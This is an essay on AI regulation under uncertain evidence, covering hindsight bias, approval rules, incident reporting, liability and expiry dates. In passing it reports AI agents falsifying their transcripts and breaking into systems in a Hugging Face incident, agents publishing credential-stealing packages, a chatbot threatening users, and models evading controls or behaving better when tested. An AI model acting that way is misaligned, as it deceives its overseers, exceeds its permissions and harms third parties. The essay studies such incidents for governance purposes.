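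Companies hold much of the evidence about harm from AI. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report explaining what had caused them. Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can readily test whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group, but subtler prejudice is harder to detect, and many effects on society don't appear in a laboratory.

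A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this success contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings. Even if each flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, a shuttle would complete nine flights safely about 39 percent of the time. A few years without an AI catastrophe would be similarly weak evidence that the yearly risk is low.

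Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. For food, an ingredient ban is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as registering models or reporting incidents, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

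The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for strong evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. They also called for a registry and incident reporting, but did not say how regulators should bring these about. Casper and colleagues would make both compulsory. They also point out that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

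Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that an industry can misuse such a demand, but critics remember them because the danger turned out to be real. Acting on preliminary evidence can also do harm, as the 1973 ban on spray adhesives did.

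The claim that process rules do little harm also needs more support. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI, but they don't estimate the cost of all 15 measures they propose. To those who fear ever stricter rules, they reply that any later restrictions would come from policymakers whom the evidence had persuaded. But American environmental impact statements grew longer because of lawsuits, not because evidence had persuaded policymakers. One of the 15 measures would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its rivals, which could make developers more careful or lead them to write longer documents.

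The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for policymakers, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change quickly, while good evidence about its risks is slow to gather. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people unprotected. The report describes both dangers without recommending particular laws. The value of waiting doesn't settle the matter, because rules can also be hard to undo. A reporting duty that expires after three years would be a smaller commitment than a permanent licensing agency.

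### What a late model would cost

Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The polemic *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes the strongest case against this idea. A slow drug review holds back a treatment for one disease, but a slow AI review could simultaneously hold back faster diagnosis, drug discovery, better computer security, cheap expert help and uses nobody has thought of yet.

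Drugs typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models are released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. A two-year review that would be tolerable for a drug could outlast an AI model's useful life. The polemic adds that large firms could afford lawyers and withstand delays more easily than start-ups and university laboratories, and that requiring permission for software that produces speech might violate the American constitution. It favours voluntary testing and early access for people who defend computer systems.

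This argument from breadth is sound but limited, because the loss from a late model is smaller than the total value of AI. People can keep using the previous model while they wait. Suppose existing models bring users benefits of $1 trillion a year, and a new one would add 10 percent. A three-month delay would then cost users $25 billion. If every yearly model arrived three months late, they would lose a similar amount each year. Each review would therefore have to prevent at least $25 billion of expected harm to be worthwhile, for instance by cutting the chance of a $25 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

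The additional 10 percent might be worth far more if the new model could do something earlier ones couldn't, such as find a cure. But the same jump in ability could make the model more dangerous. In computer security, a model that finds flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so the net effect of a delay depends partly on who gets the model first.

Neither side has shown how much a review would improve safety. The polemic doesn't estimate how long an AI review would take, and supporters of reviews have to show that reviewers could recognise a dangerous model. Delaying a release also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before it, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

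### Separate answers for routine and catastrophic harm

Most of the harms AI has caused so far fall far short of extinction. In the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt separates immediate problems, such as biased lending software, from larger dangers to infrastructure, political institutions and society as a whole. When programmers filled the website Stack Overflow with wrong answers from ChatGPT, the site banned AI-generated answers. If the ban was a mistake, the site could find that out and lift it at any time, with little harm done.

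For harms like these, a 1 percent threshold is usually unjustified. When the harm and benefit are about equal, the right threshold is 50 percent, and a regulator can adjust the rules as cases accumulate. This holds even when the total number of victims is large. Road crashes kill many people, but they happen often enough for researchers to measure the risk.

Routine harms can still be too easy to overlook. If a biased model turns down a loan applicant, the applicant may never learn why. The remedy is to measure how the model treats different groups, which is far more practical than estimating the chance of human extinction.

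Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give extra weight to the worst outcomes. This makes sense if analysts tend to omit those outcomes, or if society would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin. If analysts have already counted the full harm at a realistic probability and allowed for society's wish to avoid ruin, adding more weight counts the same danger twice.

Applying different thresholds to dangerous and ordinary uses is harder with a general-purpose model, because the same model can summarise a therapist's notes and help someone design a pathogen. If the developer can reliably remove the dangerous ability, the regulator can apply the strict threshold to that ability and let people use the rest. If the danger is that the model will escape its developer's control, the regulator has to decide on the whole model, because refusing permission for one use won't help.

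## Institutions designed to limit hindsight blame

Whatever level of risk a government accepts from advanced AI, someone has to apply that standard and answer for the result. Reformers have suggested several ways to make this accountability fairer or to limit the damage that blame does. The proposals address different parts of the argument about hindsight blame, and some have a much longer track record than others.

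| Design | What it tries to fix | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Judging officials on their reasoning, using dated records | Knowing the outcome inflates blame | Tested in experiments, not on regulators |
| Reporting and investigation without punishment | Fear of blame makes people hide mistakes | Used in aviation since the 1970s, new for AI |
| Approval before release, all at once or in stages | Harmful releases, though it creates an official to blame | Long used for drugs, proposed for AI |
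| Strict liability and safe harbours | Juries judge care in hindsight | Used in other fields, proposed for AI |
| Licensed private regulators | Government rules are slow and clumsy | Proposed, with one relevant field experiment on auditors |
| Expiry dates | Rules outlast their reasons | Used for many laws, with mixed results |
| Published estimates of lost benefits | Nobody sees what a refusal costs | Mostly proposed |

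### Answering for the reasoning

An official who expects to justify her decision may think harder about the decision, or only about how to defend it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on this in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People who knew what their audience wanted to hear tended to shift their views towards it, and people who had already committed themselves put their effort into defending their choice. People became more self-critical mainly when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would face a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know. The audience also had to care about accuracy and sound reasoning, and have a legitimate reason for asking.

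A hearing after a disaster meets few of these conditions. The official made her decision long ago, the committee's opinion is usually obvious, and the hearing is held because of the outcome. A panel that questioned officials while they were still deciding would meet more of them.

Accountability can also strengthen the bias towards refusal. In a 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people played officials deciding whether to allow a drug. Those who expected to have to justify their decisions were more attached to the status quo when changing it would create victims, and more inclined to delay the decision or pass it to someone else.

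The best evidence against relying on process accountability alone comes from forecasting. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those who answered for accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for reasoning, and the gap grew over time. The reasoning group was better at sharing useful knowledge. Those who answered for both had some of each advantage.

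The tournament scored people on many forecasts, so it doesn't vindicate the way legislators treat a drug official after one disaster. A common method is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Because the scores are averaged, one bad result has a limited effect on the score of a forecaster who is usually right.

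Suppose a reviewer estimates that each product she approves has a 5 percent chance of proving harmful, when the true figure is 10 percent. After 20 approvals, she can expect two harmful products instead of one, a difference too small to show that her estimate was wrong. After 200, she can expect 20 instead of 10. If her estimate were right, a total that high would occur by chance well under 1 percent of the time. A drug agency makes enough decisions for this test, but an agency that reviewed a handful of frontier models a year would not, so it would have to rely more on judging how its officials reasoned.

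### Reviewing a decision without its ending

Professional reviewers also need safeguards against hindsight. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care given in 21 cases in which patients were injured. The anaesthetists rated the care appropriate less often, by 31 percentage points, when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent and the rest of the case stayed the same.

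Making people think about other outcomes reduces hindsight bias more than telling them to ignore the one that occurred. That instruction had little effect on Fischhoff's students or the jurors in the flood experiment. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses. Those who had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers reported a similar benefit in 1994 among jurors who considered alternative outcomes before evaluating an auditor.

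Listing alternative outcomes can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways the British–Gurkha war might have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding them as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

A lawyer may also be able to reduce jurors' hindsight bias when a judge cannot. In a 1998 study by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, a defence lawyer used the closing argument to warn mock jurors against being "Monday morning quarterbacks", people who criticise a game after it is over. The warning reduced the bias but did not remove it.

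The simplest remedy is for a panel to judge the reasoning behind a decision before learning the outcome, using only the file as it stood on the day. Everyone already knows how a famous disaster ended, so the panel would have to review a random sample of recent decisions, including refusals, before their results were known. It would also find careless decisions that turned out well, which nobody investigates now.

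### What a decision record would hold

A panel of this kind needs a file that nobody has rewritten since the decision. The file below is a hypothetical example for the release of an AI model, and all its figures are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Date and people responsible | 3 March, with three named officials |
| Alternatives | Release to everyone now, or to 200 vetted organisations for two months first |
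| Chance of serious harm | 2% chance of a cyberattack costing $10 billion if released to everyone, 0.5% if vetted users come first |
| Expected benefits | $60 million a month to the customers who would have to wait |
| Doubts | One tester puts the first risk at 8% and explains why |
| Conditions for reversal | Withdraw the model if it evades access controls, and end the restrictions early if outside testers find the attack impractical |
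| Next review | 3 May |

Vetting reduces the average harm from $200 million to $50 million and costs customers $120 million in lost benefits, so the officials choose it by a margin of $30 million. Whether or not an attack follows, a critic can ask if 0.5 percent was an honest estimate and if the officials dealt with the tester's doubt. The record also shows that a slightly smaller risk or larger benefit would have justified immediate release.

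Catastrophes are too rare to show whether officials estimate their likelihood accurately. Officials could also predict more frequent events, such as how many ways around the safeguards outsiders will find in the first month. Their accuracy on these predictions would give some indication of how much to trust their other estimates.

Records can be uninformative because the officials writing them expect hostile readers. Officials may write that they "cannot rule out" a danger instead of giving a probability, or omit doubts that a lawyer could later quote. A rule against using honestly recorded doubts as proof of guilt would help, but it would also give companies a reason to bury real warnings among trivial ones. The rule should also cover decisions to refuse approval. Part of the FDA's complaint about the blocked diabetes drug was that the official had not documented her evidence.

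AI agents further complicate investigations, because investigators need to know what the software did as well as what people decided. Roll Call reported that at the Senate hearing in September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing group Apollo Research recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the written reasoning they produce as they work.

### Reporting mistakes without punishment

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

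The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes their names before passing on their reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

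A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can recommend rules but cannot issue them or fine anyone, and American law keeps its findings on the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages. This separation leaves regulators to weigh the cost of each recommendation, which allowed the FAA to refuse the rule on infant seats that the board wanted.

No one can say how many lives the reporting system saved, because too much else about flying has improved since the 1970s. Its clearest contribution is information about near misses, which lets investigators learn about a danger before an accident makes it look obvious.

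The main objection to immunity is that it protects negligence, since a careless pilot could report every lapse and never change. The exclusions deal with part of this problem, but an AI company may find it easier than a pilot to present a risk it took deliberately as an accident. OpenAI chose to switch off some safeguards before the Hugging Face break-in, and investigators would have to decide whether that choice was reasonable before they called the result an honest mistake.

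Full immunity for companies that report incidents may be unnecessary. Suppose outsiders would discover a concealed incident 20 percent of the time, and the fine for concealment is $50 million. Concealment then costs $10 million on average, so a company that cares only about money will report whenever the total cost of reporting, including bad publicity, is less than that. A regulator could therefore offer a reduced fine and leave victims free to sue. If the chance of discovery is only 2 percent, concealment costs $1 million on average, and even immunity might not be enough. The regulator would then need inspections or rewards for whistleblowers.

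### What AI companies have to report

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, is modeled on aviation's approach but has no comparable investigators. It depends mainly on news stories, which seldom contain enough technical detail for other developers to learn from. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and found that the database's effort to collect official responses had largely failed. Since it began in 2023, developers or users of the systems had responded to only 5.8 percent of new incidents.

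Carl Macrae, a safety researcher, identified 24 sources of risk in the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg, from the technology to the organisation behind it. He could do so because federal transport investigators had published their findings. Richards and colleagues point out that no such report exists for most AI incidents.

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that this duty is weaker than it sounds because legislators defined "serious incident" for AI systems with a particular use, before they added rules on general-purpose models. The definition covers death, serious injury, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to infrastructure, property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects,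 so a literal reading would exclude the Hugging Face break-in.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but did not report an episode in May 2026, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials.

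California's law has a worse flaw, because a developer must report a loss of control over a model, or the theft of a frontier model, only if it causes death or bodily injury. Luck can therefore determine which of two identical incidents must be reported, which writes outcome bias into the law. The threshold also keeps regulators from learning about near misses, which aviation relies on for safety lessons. When an incident does qualify, the developer need only give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

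LawAI recommends that California list observable events, such as a model evading its developer's controls, and require a report whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the state to have the power to investigate and to warn other developers confidentially. An event that happens to end harmlessly would then count the same as one that ends badly. The requirement could produce many trivial reports, since models may often evade minor controls during tests.

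Under the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further by treating companies as acting in good faith if they report everything, or by copying aviation's protection from penalties. Neither idea has a track record with AI. Investigators may also have trouble with the evidence, because some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their transcripts.

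In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) tried to measure compliance with reporting duties across 480 incidents. Among incidents serious enough to meet the threshold for the EU's reporting duty on high-risk systems, they found no evidence of an official report in 82.9 percent. But they used a program that searched public accounts for keywords, which would have missed confidential reports. Most of the incidents also happened when the duty did not apply, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

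Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring rule in 87.5 percent of incidents that companies detected themselves, compared with 5.3 percent of those that outsiders detected. Much of this gap comes from the method, because their test for monitoring partly depended on how an incident was detected. They also had only 24 internally detected incidents, and they accept that companies that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways.

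### Where an FDA for AI would fit

Reporting duties leave the company free to decide what to release, whereas approval regulation gives that decision to an official, who then faces the incentives the Friedmans described. A government has to ask whether the official could do the job at all before it asks whether she would be too cautious. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares the conditions that make approval workable for drugs with those in AI.

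| What approval needs | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A molecule | A model that customers can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known dangers | Liver damage and other effects that doctors have measured for decades | Some dangers that nobody has yet imagined |
| Tests the regulator can observe | Registered trials in hospitals | Private tests, in which a model may behave better than it does in use |
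| Activity that is hard to hide | Insurers rarely pay for unapproved drugs | Large training runs need conspicuous computing power, but small or foreign developers may escape notice |

The fit would be best if training the leading models stayed so expensive that only a few companies could do it, because a regulator could then watch those companies and the data centres they use. Companies that need approval for their next product also have a reason to behave well, as drug firms do. The fit would worsen if cheaper methods let many small laboratories build equally capable models.

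Testing is the harder problem because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Banks and their regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but the tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI testers face the same limit. A company may also neglect what it promises to do after approval. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, firms had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to.

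Requiring approval at release would also not cover the theft of an unreleased model or escapes from internal tests like OpenAI's. Covering those risks would mean requiring approval for large training runs or internal use, which would give the official many more decisions to be blamed for.

Carpenter and Ezell don't regard these obstacles as permanent. American drug law began in 1906 with a power to act against products already on sale, and Congress added approval 32 years later, after scientists had developed better tests. Registration and incident reports could similarly lead to approval rules for AI, although this gradual approach fails if the first serious accident is irreversible. Carpenter and Ezell also reject the claim that regulation only grows, pointing to deregulation in many industries. An earlier draft, Carpenter's *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024),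 suggested that AI rules may be easier to reverse than others, which would make experiments with them less risky.

American politicians took up the idea in 2026. In May, after reports that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models, Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance criticized the veto in the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026). He argued that fearful officials hold back good drugs and would also hold back AI. As evidence, he cited the approval of 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, although the number in testing had risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward.

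Those figures don't show growing caution, because most drugs that entered testing after 2022 could not have been ready by 2025. The order Trump signed in June asked only for voluntary access, so the United States still has no example of AI approval regulation to learn from.

### Release in stages

Malladi's regulator allows limited use instead of choosing between a ban and full approval. Staged release puts this into practice. A developer gives a model to a few vetted users, checks for problems, and then gives more users access. This addresses officials' caution by making mistakes easier to correct, and it reduces the lost benefit because some people can use the product immediately.

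The number of users in each stage determines how rare a problem it is likely to reveal. If a model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such harm. With 30,000 users, that chance falls to about 5 percent. A small trial is therefore good for finding common problems, but a clean result is only weak evidence that there are no rare ones.

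Staged release can also miss problems in a developer's internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners in June and to the public on 9 July. According to LawAI, the Hugging Face incident, which involved agents using that model, was already under way by the public release. Monitoring the partners would not have revealed trouble in an internal test. A regulator using stages would also have to set conditions for internal testing and check that they were met before allowing the next stage.

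### Liability without a verdict on care

A government can also leave release decisions to companies and make them pay for any harm that results. Under negligence law, they pay only if they took too little care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote this test as a formula. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P·L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. As in the flood experiment, the jury estimates P after the harm has happened.

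Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 to 3 percent. It prevents $2 million of harm on average, so a sensible company skips it. But if jurors looking back think it would have cut the chance by 4 points, they will find the company negligent. The company would then pay an average of $5 million in damages if it skipped the precaution, so it spends the $3 million to protect itself.

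Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so jurors don't have to judge its care. Suppose a $3 million precaution would reduce the company's expected damages from $5 million to $3 million. Its total expected cost would be $6 million with the precaution and $5 million without it, so the company would correctly skip it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also warned that criminal laws on hacking may require proof of intent, a standard written with human offenders in mind.

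Strict liability can also block useful products. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion from a model that brings its users another $8 billion in benefits but causes an expected $3 billion of harm to other people. The benefits exceed the harm by $7 billion, but a company that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence law, the company could release the model and pay nothing for the harm if it took reasonable care.

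Vaccine makers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits led several to stop production. In 1986 Congress created a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose pays for it, so everyone who buys vaccines shares the cost of the injuries.

Crawford prefers liability to review and approval. His main example is the reform of American factory law in the early twentieth century, which made it easier for injured workers to get compensation. He says the reform gave employers a reason to invest in safety and eventually cut injuries by around 90 percent, though he doesn't claim that liability solves everything. But machinery, medicine and factory inspection also changed over those decades. In coal mining, the economic historian Price Fishback found that fatal accidents rose where states adopted the new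 rules. Miners worked out of their bosses' sight and earned more by working faster, and compensation made injuries less costly to them.

A safe harbour is a compromise between negligence liability and immunity. If a company passed an approved audit before an accident, a court would treat it as having taken reasonable care, or at least presume that it had. The jury then considers a certificate dated before the harm. Ohio has offered a defence of this kind since 2018 to companies that follow recognised cybersecurity standards and still suffer a data breach. A company might do what the audit requires but ignore a new threat outside it, so the defence should lapse if the company knew of a serious danger that the auditor had missed.

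None of these rules works well for harm larger than a company can pay for. Compulsory insurance helps, but its coverage is limited. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, which together would provide about $16 billion after an accident. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a company causes a small accident, courts should also punish it for the risk of a larger one. Suppose an AI agent does $1 million of damage in an incident that had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The court would add $10 billion, the expected damage from the larger disaster. Companies would then have a reason to prevent catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages. But a jury would have to estimate the one in 1,000 chance after the accident,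 so hindsight could distort the estimate and change the award by billions of dollars.

### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the goals of regulation and license private firms to work out how to meet them. AI companies would have to hire one of these private regulators. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could lose their licences if they failed to meet the government's goals. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire one.

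The main example is testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An expert group would license only testers whose work justified "high confidence" that the model would not help. The group would have to judge the quality of the tests, because it could not reasonably wait to see whether attacks occurred.

Like the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, these regulators would be under pressure from both sides, and the balance would depend on how closely the government watched them. Hadfield and Clark point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. They also cite the underfunded oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. If only two or three companies build frontier models, there may be too few customers to support competing regulators.

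They also expect that legislators might take over after a well-publicised accident and dictate detailed rules. Private regulation would therefore not prevent a regulatory ratchet. If companies thought a takeover likely, they might stop cooperating with their regulators before any accident happened.

Nobody has tested the full design, but an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested one part of it. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported levels just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator, which randomly assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The result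 supports licensed auditors but is evidence against letting AI companies choose their own.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date addresses the claim that rules outlast their reasons. When a rule is due to expire, its supporters have to show that it is worth keeping, so critics don't have to win a repeal.

The American law that lets the FDA charge fees for reviewing drugs expires every five years, and Congress has renewed it each time since 1992. Congress gave the FDA extra powers after Vioxx as part of the 2007 renewal, so an expiry date can be a chance to add rules as well as remove them. Because the FDA relies on the fees to pay its reviewers, Congress can hardly let the law lapse, and anyone who wants to attach an amendment is therefore in a strong position.

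Expiry dates can also produce routine renewals. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that would close state agencies unless legislators voted to keep them, and about three dozen states had similar laws within five years. Several states later repealed theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and seldom led to the closure of an important agency. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, but its opponents were well organised and controlled Congress. A forgotten AI reporting rule would have no strong defenders or opponents, so whether legislators renewed it might depend on events in the month before the vote.

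A scheduled review works better if the original law specifies what evidence should count. For an incident-reporting rule, legislators could ask how many reports led to a repair or warning, and how much staff time the reports took. They could also fix the review date and allow short extensions, so that the outcome didn't depend on a recent accident or a busy legislature.

### Publishing the cost of waiting

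The remaining design would make lost benefits easier to see by requiring a regulator to estimate them whenever it refused or delayed a product. Suppose 40,000 patients a year could use a drug that has a 60 percent chance of working. The drug would cut their death rate by 2 percentage points if it worked and raise it by 1 point if it failed. A six-month delay would affect 20,000 patients. On average, the delay would lead to 240 more deaths because the drug might have worked and 80 fewer because it might have failed, a net loss of 160 lives. The regulator would have to explain what it expected to learn in those six months that would justify this loss.

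The FDA took a smaller step in 2025, when it began publishing the letters that tell companies why it has not approved their drugs. It had previously kept many of these letters confidential. Outsiders can now check the agency's reasons, which makes it harder for companies to mislead investors about a refusal. But the letters don't include an estimate of what patients lose by waiting.

Even full publication would probably leave some of the imbalance in blame, as Baron and Hershey's experiment with gambles suggested. Companies, which supply much of the evidence, would also exaggerate their products' benefits, while an agency defending a refusal would prefer a low estimate of them. An outside body could check old estimates against what happened in countries that approved the product earlier, but it could not do this for an AI model that no country had released.
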